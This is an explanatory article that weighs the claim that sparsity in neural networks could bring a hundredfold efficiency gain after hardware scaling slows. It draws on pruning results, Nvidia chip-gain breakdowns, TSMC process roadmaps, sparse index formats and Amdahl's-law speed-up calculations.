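# Sparsity as a second large efficiency gain for deep learning after hardware scaling

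## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and most of its arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers. Many of those numbers are zero, or so close to zero that replacing them with zero hardly changes the network's output. Sparsity is the fraction of values that are zero or that the computer can skip. Density is one minus the sparsity, so a network at 90% sparsity has a density of 10%. Because a product with zero adds nothing to a sum, a machine that skipped every zero in that network could in principle do a tenth of the work and store a tenth of the numbers.

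Researchers have been removing connections from neural networks, a practice called pruning, since the late 1980s. In 2021, Torsten Hoefler, Dan Alistarh, Tal Ben-Nun, Nikoli Dryden and Alexandra Peste, of ETH Zürich and IST Austria, surveyed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*. They credited much of deep learning's progress to a "nearly 1 million times increase in computational capability" since the 1990s, and warned that the sources of that increase were ending. They wrote that sparsity could potentially bring a second "jump". They put its size at "up to two orders of magnitude", a factor of up to 100, in both computation and storage, and thought it possible "even with current methods".

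### One layer by hand

A network turns an input into an output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes on another list. The network computes new activations for every input. Each layer also holds a grid of numbers, or matrix, whose entries are called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

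To run the layer, the computer goes through the matrix row by row. It multiplies each weight in the row by the activation in the matching position and adds up the products, which gives one number of the output. Then it usually applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a layer with twelve weights:

```
   weights           input     output     after ReLU

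 2   0   0   1         1          5           5
 0   0   3   0         4          6           6
 0  -1   0   0         2         -4           0
                       3
```

A dense computation treats zeros like any other number and performs all twelve multiplications. Eight of them involve a zero weight, so the sparsity is 8/12, or 67%. A computation that skips those eight produces the same output with four multiplications: 2×1 and 1×3 in the top row, 3×2 in the middle row, and −1×4 in the bottom row.

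If s is the sparsity, a fraction 1−s of the work remains and the ideal gain is 1/(1−s). The gain is 2 times at 50% sparsity, 5 times at 80%, 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. It rises steeply as sparsity approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% removes only nine more of every hundred original weights but multiplies the gain by ten, and a method that reaches only 98% gets half the gain it would get at 99%.

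In the formula, s must be the share of all the work that disappears, even when a paper reports the sparsity of only one component. In Computer Architecture Today's *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Trevor Gale lists a translation model in which ReLU gives 97.5% sparsity. With that figure as s, the formula gives 40 times less work. The actual reduction for the model was 1.3 times, because most of its operations were outside the part that ReLU made sparse.

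Even a correct value of s gives only the theoretical number of operations avoided. The memory saved is different because the computer must also store the positions of the remaining weights. The time or energy saved on a real machine also depends on how efficiently the chip handles irregular gaps between those weights. The ideal gain assumes that the savings in operations, memory, and time or energy are all equal.

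### What a network can skip

The zeros in the example's weight matrix are static sparsity, because they are there whatever the input. If the input began with 0 instead of 1, the product 2×0 would drop out as well, but only for that input, and this is dynamic sparsity. In *Computation on Sparse Neural Networks*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2020) note that static sparsity fixes the amount of computation in advance, while dynamic sparsity makes it depend on the data, so an easy input can need less computation than a hard one. Hoefler and colleagues call the two kinds model and ephemeral sparsity, and instead use "static" and "dynamic" for whether the pattern of zeros changes during training.

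Four parts of a network offer something to skip.

Weights are the oldest target for sparsity. Pruning permanently sets some of them to zero, so the sparsity is static. More training usually follows to recover accuracy.

Networks that use ReLU produce zero activations automatically. In the example, ReLU turned the −4 into 0, so the next layer can skip every weight that would have multiplied it. On random inputs, about half of the activations would become zero this way, and Hoefler and colleagues cite measurements of up to 90% in some layers of image-recognition networks.

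In a mixture of experts, a layer contains several whole sub-networks, called experts, in parallel. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sun and colleagues describe an early design that used two or three experts out of thousands. This saves operations but not storage, because every expert has to stay available in case the router picks it. A model's active parameters, the weights that process a given token, are therefore only some of the weights it stores.

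In the attention step, a language model compares each token with the others in the text. Each comparison is a link, so a text of N tokens has N² possible links, or about 4.2 million at 2,048 tokens, a long text for the models of 2021. If the model compared each token with only 128 others, one link in sixteen would remain, and the ideal gain would be 16 for that step alone. The remaining links can follow a fixed pattern (static sparsity) or depend on the text (dynamic sparsity).

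### The argument in steps

The hardware half of the argument needs three more terms. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule, published by Robert Dennard in 1974, that transistors can shrink without drawing more power per unit of chip area. Specialisation is the design of chips for one class of computation, so that less energy goes on general-purpose control. With these, the case made by Hoefler and colleagues runs as follows:

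1. Moore's law, Dennard scaling and specialisation raised computing capability nearly a million-fold between the 1990s and 2020, and this was one of the main drivers of progress in deep learning.
2. All three are ending, so progress may stall.
3. Existing methods can make networks 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy.
4. Efficient hardware can turn the smaller size into matching savings of computation, storage and energy.
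5. Therefore sparsity could bring a second jump in capability, of up to 100 times.

Sparse networks would remain more efficient than dense ones by the same factor even if chips kept improving. An end to hardware progress would make that gain more urgent, and would be the reason to call it a *second* jump rather than one more optimisation.

Records of chip performance so far only partly support the claim that hardware gains are ending. Rahman's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the rise in 16-bit performance at 36% a year. Rahman (2024) estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year. But specialisation may have a limit. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) cites Fuchs and Wentzlaff's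 forecast of an "accelerator wall", which chips would reach because heat stops them from using all their transistors at once.

The survey's claim that networks can shrink 10 to 100 times can be tested by comparing accuracy before and after pruning on networks that people use. Experiments on sparse activations, experts and attention are also relevant, although the survey's figure refers to model size and therefore to weights.

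Testing the claim about hardware requires measuring running time and energy use. Hoefler and colleagues themselves cited a 2017 experiment in which a graphics processor (GPU) took longer to run a 90% sparse workload than to run the same workload with every zero computed. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that sparse computation keeps the hardware gains dense computation already has. According to Gale's post in Computer Architecture Today, the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip for multiplying a sparse matrix by a dense one was a sixteenth of its dense peak, because the chip's specialised matrix units handled dense matrices. A sparse network that runs at a sixteenth of the dense speed needs about 94% sparsity just to break even.

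### What the factor of 100 rests on

Hoefler and colleagues give no calculation for the sentence about a second jump. Its basis appears a few pages earlier, where they report that the methods they surveyed can reduce model size 10 to 100 times, with "corresponding theoretical gains in computational, storage, and energy efficiency". The next sentence begins "If those speedups are realized in efficient hardware implementations". In their conclusion, they again write of a "theoretical 10–100x improvement". The peer-reviewed version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in September 2021, keeps the claim and the hardware condition almost word for word. Hoefler and colleagues therefore did not report a measured hundredfold speed-up, and it would be unfair to them to quote the figure as if they had.

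The theoretical factor of 100 needs 99% sparsity, and the survey's clearest examples at that level are the small LeNet networks, which read handwritten digits. Hoefler and colleagues warn against judging a method by that task alone. ResNet-50, a much-studied network for recognising objects in photographs, is a harder test. They found that pruning it could save 50 to 80% of the operations without significant loss of accuracy, "leading to a potential speedup of up to 5x". One of the much smaller versions of ResNet-50 keeps about 281,000 of some 25 million weights, roughly a ninetieth, but it classifies 66% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for the dense network.

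The gain also depends a good deal on how oversized the network was before pruning. Sun and colleagues give typical sparsities of 90 to 97% for older, heavily oversized networks and 50 to 70% for compact ones designed for phones. The ideal gains at those sparsities are 10 to 33 times for the older networks and 2 to 3.3 times for the compact ones. Gale estimates that pruning typically achieves a gain of 3 to 5 times without loss of quality.

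Hoefler, the lead author, has since given a lower figure for sparsity alone, a fifth of the upper bound of 2021. In a June 2025 talk, *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models*, he described image and language models at 95% sparsity with essentially the same quality and "up to 20x cheaper". Since 1/(1−s) is 20 at 95% sparsity, this looks like the ideal gain again rather than a measured one. He still spoke of 100 times, but for model compression as a whole, which includes quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits).

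### A jump and a rate

Even if sparsity delivered the full factor of 100, it would be a different kind of gain from the hardware progress it is meant to follow. The million-fold hardware gain is about 20 doublings, while a hundredfold gain is 6.6, or about a third as many. The hardware gain also compounded over roughly thirty years, at about one doubling every eighteen months, rather than arriving in one jump.

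*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives a formula for comparing gains from sparsity with gains from hardware. If efficiency improves by a factor R over Δt years, the rate is log₂(R)/Δt doublings a year. A hundredfold gain from sparsity over ten years would average 0.66 doublings a year, about the same pace as hardware gains since the 1990s, but it would add no further doublings after the tenth year.

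The number of years of ordinary progress that a jump in efficiency represents depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year at the height of Moore's law and by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, though much of that growth comes from buying more chips rather than from better ones.

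| Yearly growth | Source | Years to reach 10 times | Years to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (general-purpose processors, 2008–2013) | Thompson and Spanuth | 30 | 60 |
| 36% (machine-learning chips, 16-bit) | Rahman | 7.5 | 15 |
| 48% (processors at the height of Moore's law) | Thompson and Spanuth | 6 | 12 |
| 400% (training compute of leading models) | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 2.9 |

A hundredfold gain equals fifteen years of improvement in machine-learning chips at the present pace, and it would last because every later improvement in chips would multiply it. But it would cover less than three years of growth in training compute.

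Lu wants a rate because returns diminish. A model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls as a power of the computation used. With the exponent Lu uses for illustration, 0.063, a hundredfold increase in computation removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss, and another hundredfold increase removes about a quarter of what is left.

Sparsity could keep producing efficiency gains if the methods kept improving, and Hoefler and colleagues saw progress in pruning accelerating as they wrote. But each doubling of the ideal gain requires halving the density without losing accuracy, so sparsity must rise from 90% to 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75%. Gale surveyed roughly the same literature in Computer Architecture Today and found limited progress on the highest compression ratios.

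## What hardware progress delivered and what remains

The argument for a second large efficiency gain starts from the claim that Moore's law, Dennard scaling and specialisation are all ending. Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, before deep learning took off. Moore's law has slowed but not stopped. Specialisation produced most of the gains in deep-learning chips after 2012, and some forms of it now have little room for further improvement.

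### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch fills or empties a small store of electric charge, and the size of that store is the capacitance. The power that a transistor uses for switching, its dynamic power, is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second.

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its length and width. It takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, as Moore's law describes. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value, and under Dennard's rule engineers lower the voltage by the same factor. A smaller transistor also switches faster, so the frequency can rise by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about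 half, of its old power. Since its area has also halved, the power density is unchanged. The chip now has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, so it can do 2.8 times the work with no extra heat.

Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. If the voltage doesn't change, each transistor's new power is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times the old, or about the same, so twice as many transistors use about twice the power.

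Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. This leakage uses power even when the transistor is idle. By the mid-2000s it was so large that further cuts in voltage would have added about as much leakage power as they saved elsewhere.

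*Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), a report on the future of computer architecture, also dates the end of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s and says that energy per operation then became the main limit on performance. Voltage continued to fall, but *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) notes that for years it had fallen by less than Dennard's rule requires.

Chips kept gaining transistors under Moore's law, but they could no longer power all of them at once. If voltage and frequency stay constant, each smaller transistor uses 0.7 times the power of the old one, so twice as many need 1.4 times the old total. On the old power budget, only about 70% of them can switch at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimates the resulting loss of performance. In its model, a large chip with 5-nanometre transistors could have about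 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip, but an 800-watt power limit reduces that to about 300 times.

Dark silicon made specialisation attractive because designers can use the spare area for circuits that each do one job efficiently. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes how a chip powers on these circuits only when needed, though they require extra transistors.

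### Where a factor of 5,000 came from

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, gives the most detailed account of the gains since then. It compares the K20X, a graphics processor from 2012, with the B200 from 2024. Peak performance in inference (running a trained model) rose a little over 5,000 times, from 3.94 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations a second. Dally attributes the increase to five sources. The last column converts each factor to doublings.

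| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 1.6 |
| Die size | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1 |

The combined gain is 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,800, or about one doubling a year for twelve years. Smaller transistors account for fewer than two of those twelve doublings.

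The spacing of the metal wires, which Dally thinks is the measure that matters, shrank slightly less than threefold, and performance per watt improved about threefold. The process names suggest a larger contribution, since 28 divided by 4 is 7, but in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally called those numbers "a little bit made up". Peak performance rose twelvefold between the P100 and the Q8000, two chips that he assigns to the same 16-nanometre process, so almost none of that gain can have come from smaller transistors.

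Smaller number formats gave the largest gain because the energy needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two 32-bit numbers require 1,024 one-bit products and two 4-bit numbers only 16. Measured energies fit this rule well. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces a table in which an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, about 16 times as much for four times the bits. The energy needed for addition grows only about in proportion to the number of bits.

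By this rule, moving from 32 bits to 4 should have gained a factor of 64, twice what Dally counts. In his 2023 slides, the gain from 32 bits to 8 is a factor of 16, as the rule predicts. In the 2024 slides, going from 8 bits to 4 adds only a factor of 2, where the rule predicts 4.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's engineers had to place those values well. In the company's NVFP4 format, each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that fits the available values to that group. The scale factor takes 8 bits, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. The engineers also clip rare large numbers so that more of the 16 values fall where most of the numbers are. Dally says the resulting accuracy is close to that of an ordinary 6-bit format.

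The factor for die size arises because Nvidia sells two dies (separate pieces of silicon) as one B200. Each die is as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Dally admitted in the 2026 lecture that the gain for a single die is "really 2,500".

The sparsity factor applies only to networks with two zeros in every group of four weights, a pattern that chips since the A100 can exploit. Dally's chart uses dense performance up to 2018 and sparse performance from the A100 onwards, so the overall gain for a dense network is about 2,500 times rather than 5,000, and about 1,250 times per die.

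Dally also gives 1,250 as the gain in energy efficiency, but for a different reason. Efficiency is performance divided by power, so a 5,000-fold rise in performance and a 1,250-fold rise in efficiency imply that power per chip rose fourfold. This matches Nvidia's ratings of 235 watts for the K20X and about 1,000 for the B200. Power also rose between neighbouring generations. Dally's 2022 slides for the computing society ACM list the A100 at 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 400 watts, and his 2023 slides list the H100 at about 4,000 trillion and 700 watts. Performance rose 3.2 times, power 1.75 times and efficiency 1.8 times. The efficiency figure is the relevant one for anyone limited by electricity rather than by the number of chips.

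All these numbers are peaks, and programs rarely reach them. Nvidia had about a week to tune the software before it first submitted its H100 to the MLPerf benchmark. Six months later, the same hardware ran two and a half to three times as fast, Dally said in the 2026 lecture. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The A100 reads 2 terabytes a second from memory and the B200 reads 8, a fourfold increase, while peak operations per second rose sixteenfold.

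### How much overhead is left to remove

Complex instructions were a gain from specialisation in the narrow sense, because they reduced the energy spent on control. Before calculating anything, a processor must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. On Nvidia's graphics processors this takes about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. (Dally converts all his figures to a 45-nanometre process.) An instruction that does one multiplication and one addition spends 1.5 picojoules on arithmetic, so the overhead takes twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic.

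Nvidia addressed this by making each instruction do more. The V100, from 2017, introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 128 operations. If the overhead uses h times as much energy as the arithmetic, removing all the overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of 1 + h. The table applies this formula to Dally's energy figures.

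| What one instruction does | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of arithmetic | Most that removing it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 2000% | 21 times |
| Four multiplications and additions | 6 | 500% | 6 times |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% | 1.27 times |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% | 1.19 times |

Dally's slides put the overhead of the two matrix instructions at 22% and 16%. Those figures roughly match the overhead as a share of total energy (30 out of 140 picojoules, and 30 out of 190), while his 2000% and 500% figures are relative to the arithmetic energy alone. The conclusion is the same on either measure. In 2026 he put the overhead of current chips at about 11%, so a design with no overhead would be only 11 or 12% more efficient.

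General-purpose processors waste far more energy. Dally's 2023 slides include a processor that uses 250 picojoules to execute a 16-bit addition instruction, although the addition itself needs only 0.032 picojoules. This overhead is why Ceze and colleagues could report that specialised hardware is up to 10,000 times as efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip. But a computation gets that gain only once, when it moves to specialised hardware, and deep learning already runs on such hardware.

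Number formats are also nearing their lower limit. Engineers have halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and only two halvings remain before one bit. Those two would improve efficiency 16 times if each quadrupled it, as the rule for multiplication suggests, or 4 times if each only doubled it, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did in Dally's count. Both figures optimistically assume that networks stay accurate with one-bit numbers.

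In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that one bit is not the limit, because arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store symbols in less than one bit each on average. That would save memory and the energy of moving data. It would help less with the arithmetic, because a chip normally has to unpack compressed numbers before multiplying them.

At the workshop where he presented the 2024 slides, Dally said that the gains from number formats and complex instructions were largely exhausted. He expected the next generation of efficiency gains to come from better use of sparsity, according to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025). But he also told a questioner that number representation still had potential, and in 2026 he saw "room for a bunch of doublings". Still, as Nvidia's chief scientist, he has reason to be optimistic about Nvidia's methods,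 which makes his remark about their exhaustion more credible.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, of Princeton University, studied how much of the progress in specialised chips, or accelerators, came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors to model the improvement expected from a chip's physical properties alone (its transistors, area, frequency and power). They then divided the actual improvement of specialised chips by the expected improvement and called the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 1 means that designers used their transistors no better than before.

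For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold in about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a specialisation return of only 1.7. Graphics processors drew video-game frames 13 to 16 times as fast over the generations Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, with a return between 1.0 and 1.6. The exception was image recognition with neural networks on chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, where the return reached 6, though Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured.

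They inferred that specialised chips depend heavily on the transistor progress they were meant to replace. Once transistors stop improving, designers run out of better ways to arrange a fixed number of them, a limit called the accelerator wall. To estimate where it lies, the researchers assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process and extended past trends to that point. The ranges below come from two projections, one in which gains grow in proportion to physical improvement and one in which they grow only with its logarithm.

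| Computation | Performance gain so far | Further performance | Further efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 600 | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |
| Video decoding | 64 | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
| Graphics | 16 | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image-recognition networks | 22.5 | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |

The assumption about 5 nanometres was wrong, as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of Nvidia's chips, has moved on to a 2-nanometre generation. Ceze and colleagues were also too pessimistic. In 2016 they reported an emerging consensus that transistor scaling would end within six to nine years, or by 2025 at the latest.

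The split between transistors and design also looks like the opposite of Dally's, since he credits the manufacturing process with a factor of only 3 out of 5,000. Part of the difference arises because Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit transistors with everything that having more of them makes possible, including more units working in parallel, while Dally credits the process only with the improvement in performance per watt.

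More importantly, a Bitcoin chip has to compute one fixed function exactly, since a single wrong bit ruins the result. A post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, uses the term "computational confinement" for such cases. Neural networks are much less confined, because they still work after engineers round their numbers to 4 bits or remove some of their weights. Chip designers could therefore change the computation as well as the circuits, and Dally's largest factor came from changing the computation. Sparsity is another change of this kind. The accelerator wall is therefore a weaker limit for deep learning than for Bitcoin, although it would apply to a network that tolerates no further rounding or pruning.

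### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots the number of transistors on general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The graph does not cover graphics processors, which are more relevant to deep learning, but both kinds of processor depend on the same manufacturers.

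TSMC's targets show how small the gains from new chip processes have become. *Proliferating AI Advancements* (Keller, 2025), a TSMC newsletter article, compares the company's planned A14 process with N2, the first of its 2-nanometre generation. A14 will run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and will fit about 20% more onto a given area. TSMC scheduled N2 for volume production in late 2025 and A14 for 2028. Moore's law would bring 2.8 times as many transistors in three years, whereas density that grows 20% every three years takes about eleven years to double.

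AI chips are more likely to use A16, a process that supplies power through the back of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 chips use 15 to 20% less power or run 8 to 10% faster than chips made on N2P, an improved version of N2, with 7 to 10% higher density. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027, a year later than planned.

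Another way to get more transistors is to put more silicon into each package. TSMC (2026) already produces packages 5.5 times the largest area its equipment can print at once, and plans packages 14 times that area for 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies. This continues the trend behind Dally's factor for die size and has the same drawback. Ten dies need roughly ten times the power of one, apart from what they save by communicating over shorter distances.

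The efficiency of AI chips has kept improving quickly despite the small steps in manufacturing. In 2024, Rahman estimated a gain of about 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives that rate in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance per watt of complete systems rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips.

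Growth of 40% a year compounds to a factor of 57 over twelve years, far below Dally's 1,250. Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Pilz and colleagues rank the leading systems by 16-bit performance and leave out sparsity, so switching to 4-bit numbers or sparse weights doesn't raise their figures. Dally includes both, and together they account for a factor of 64.

By a rough estimate, smaller transistors still contribute about a third of the present yearly gain in efficiency, and designers have to find the rest. A process that uses 25 to 30% less power does 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule, or 10 to 13% more each year over the three years between N2 and A14.

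The computing performance a dollar buys has also grown, by an estimated 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, according to Epoch AI. Its measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so halving the bits while doubling the speed counts as no progress. Growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped when Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, took over the market. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years also averages 49% a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

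### Slower progress from different sources

Hardware progress now comes from different sources and has slowed in places, but it has not stopped. This is a serious objection to the premise of Hoefler and colleagues. When their survey appeared in 2021, Dennard scaling had been over for about fifteen years, and Nvidia's leading chip was the A100. Three years later, the B200 had 16 times the A100's peak performance. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that Dally expected rapid gains to continue even as those from Moore's law diminished.

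But many of the gains that replaced Dennard scaling can happen only once. For a rough projection of the twelve years after the B200, suppose that number formats shrink to one bit for a factor of 4 to 16, that all remaining instruction overhead disappears for a factor of 1.1, and that TSMC repeats the step from N2 to A14 four times for a factor of 3.2 to 4.2. Together, these would improve efficiency by a factor of 14 to 74, compared with 1,250 over the previous twelve years, or by 25 to 43% a year instead of 81%. The projection may well be too low because it leaves out sparsity, more efficient data movement, new kinds of memory and anything that nobody has thought of yet.

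The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Large gains remain, but Dally's two biggest sources, which together supplied almost nine of his twelve doublings, cannot supply nine more. This makes sparsity more valuable than it was in 2012. However, Nvidia has already counted one doubling from sparsity as part of hardware progress, so sparsity is not a separate second jump that begins when that progress ends.

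Rising demand is a better reason for urgency than an end to hardware gains. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while their energy efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34, so their power needs doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

Sparse hardware is harder to justify while dense chips keep improving. Dense chips improve by 40% a year, which doubles their efficiency in about two years. A specialized sparse chip that is twice as efficient as today's dense chips but takes two years longer to reach the market would therefore have no efficiency advantage when it arrived.

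## How zeros become saved memory, time and energy

The savings in memory, time and energy are usually smaller than the ideal gain of 1/(1−s), and the memory shortfall is the easiest to calculate.

### Storing the positions

In a dense matrix, a weight's place in memory determines its row and column. If the zeros are not stored, the computer needs an index to locate the remaining weights. Hoefler and colleagues describe several index formats, four of which appear below, applied to the twelve-weight matrix from the first section, with rows (2, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). Each format also stores the nonzero values 2, 1, 3 and −1, and positions count from zero.

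```
bitmap                  1001 0010 0100
coordinate              0  3  6  9
delta                   0  3  3  3
compressed sparse row   columns 0 3 2 1   row starts 0 2 3
```

A bitmap holds one bit for every position in the matrix, 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 for a zero. The coordinate format lists the position of each nonzero weight, counting row by row. Delta coding lists the distance from one nonzero weight to the next, a smaller number that fits in fewer bits. Compressed sparse row, or CSR, lists each nonzero weight's column and adds a short list of where each row begins among the stored values. The smallest format is not always the fastest, because a processor can jump straight to any row with CSR but has to add up all the earlier distances with delta coding.

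Hoefler and colleagues compare the formats on a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of 8-bit weights, which takes up 800 million bits (800 Mbit) when dense. At 90% sparsity, 10 million weights remain, and their values need 80 Mbit. A bitmap, with one bit for each of the 100 million positions, adds 100 Mbit, which is more than half of the 180 Mbit total. The compressed matrix is therefore 4.4 times smaller than the dense one, whereas storing the values alone would make it 10 times smaller.

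A bitmap uses one bit per original weight, however few weights remain, so with 8-bit weights it can never reduce storage by more than a factor of 8. Delta coding, which stores the gaps between remaining weights, works better at high sparsity. If every gap is under 1,000, as Hoefler and colleagues assume, each fits in 10 bits. At 99% sparsity, a model with 100 million weights keeps one million, each needing 8 bits for its value and 10 for its gap. Storage falls from 800 Mbit to 18 Mbit, a factor of about 44, compared with 100 if the gaps took no space.

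| Format | Size of index | Saving at 50% sparsity | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmap | 1 bit per position | 1.6 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Coordinate | 27 bits per remaining weight | 0.5 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Delta | 10 bits per remaining weight | 0.9 | 4.4 | 44 |
| CSR | 14 bits per remaining weight, plus row starts | 0.7 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Ideal | none | 2 | 10 | 100 |

A saving below 1 means the compressed matrix takes more memory than the dense one. This happens with three of the four formats at 50% sparsity.

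The survey recommends delta coding above 80% sparsity. With 10-bit gaps, however, delta coding takes more space than the bitmap until sparsity reaches 90%. To match the bitmap at 80%, the gaps would have to fit in 5 bits. Occasional gaps that are too long to fit matter less, because the computer can store an extra zero partway across. If the nonzero weights of the 99% sparse matrix are placed at random, only about 40 of the million gaps exceed 1,000.

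There is a limit to how much the index can be compressed. For randomly placed nonzero weights with density d, the information-theoretic minimum is an average of −d log₂ d − (1−d) log₂(1−d) bits per position. That is 0.47 bits at 90% sparsity and 0.08 at 99%, so storage for 8-bit weights can shrink by at most about 6.3 times in the first case and 50 in the second. The index takes up a larger share of storage when the weights have fewer bits.

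### From fewer operations to less time

Let e be the speed of a sparse computation relative to a dense one, counting only useful multiplications. A chip that does 100 multiplications in a given time on dense matrices, but only 50 useful ones on sparse matrices, has an e of 0.5. A sparse operation has a fraction 1−s of the work and does it at a fraction e of the speed, so

speed-up of the operation = e / (1 − s)

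At 90% sparsity, the operation runs 5 times as fast if e is 0.5, but no faster than before if e is 0.1.

Most programs also do work that sparsity leaves alone. If the operation takes up a share f of the dense running time, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f × (1 − s) / e)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a program gets faster. Suppose an operation takes 90% of the running time and has 90% sparsity and an e of 0.5. The rest of the program still takes 0.1 of the original time, and the sparse operation takes 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18. The total is 0.28, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

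| Share of running time (f) | Sparsity (s) | Relative speed (e) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.5 | 34 |
| 99.5% | 99.75% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 100% | 99% | 1 | 100 |

For a run to become 100 times faster, all of its work must finish in 1% of the original time. The operation made sparse must therefore have taken more than 99% of the dense run, because the rest does not speed up. If it took 99.5% and e is 0.5, pruning can keep only one weight in 400. The theoretical factor of 100 assumes the case in the last row, where all the work is sparse and runs at full dense speed.

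The same formula accounts for the translation model that Gale described, in which 97.5% sparsity reduced the work by a factor of only 1.3. If e is set to 1, so that the formula measures operations rather than time, f is about 24%.

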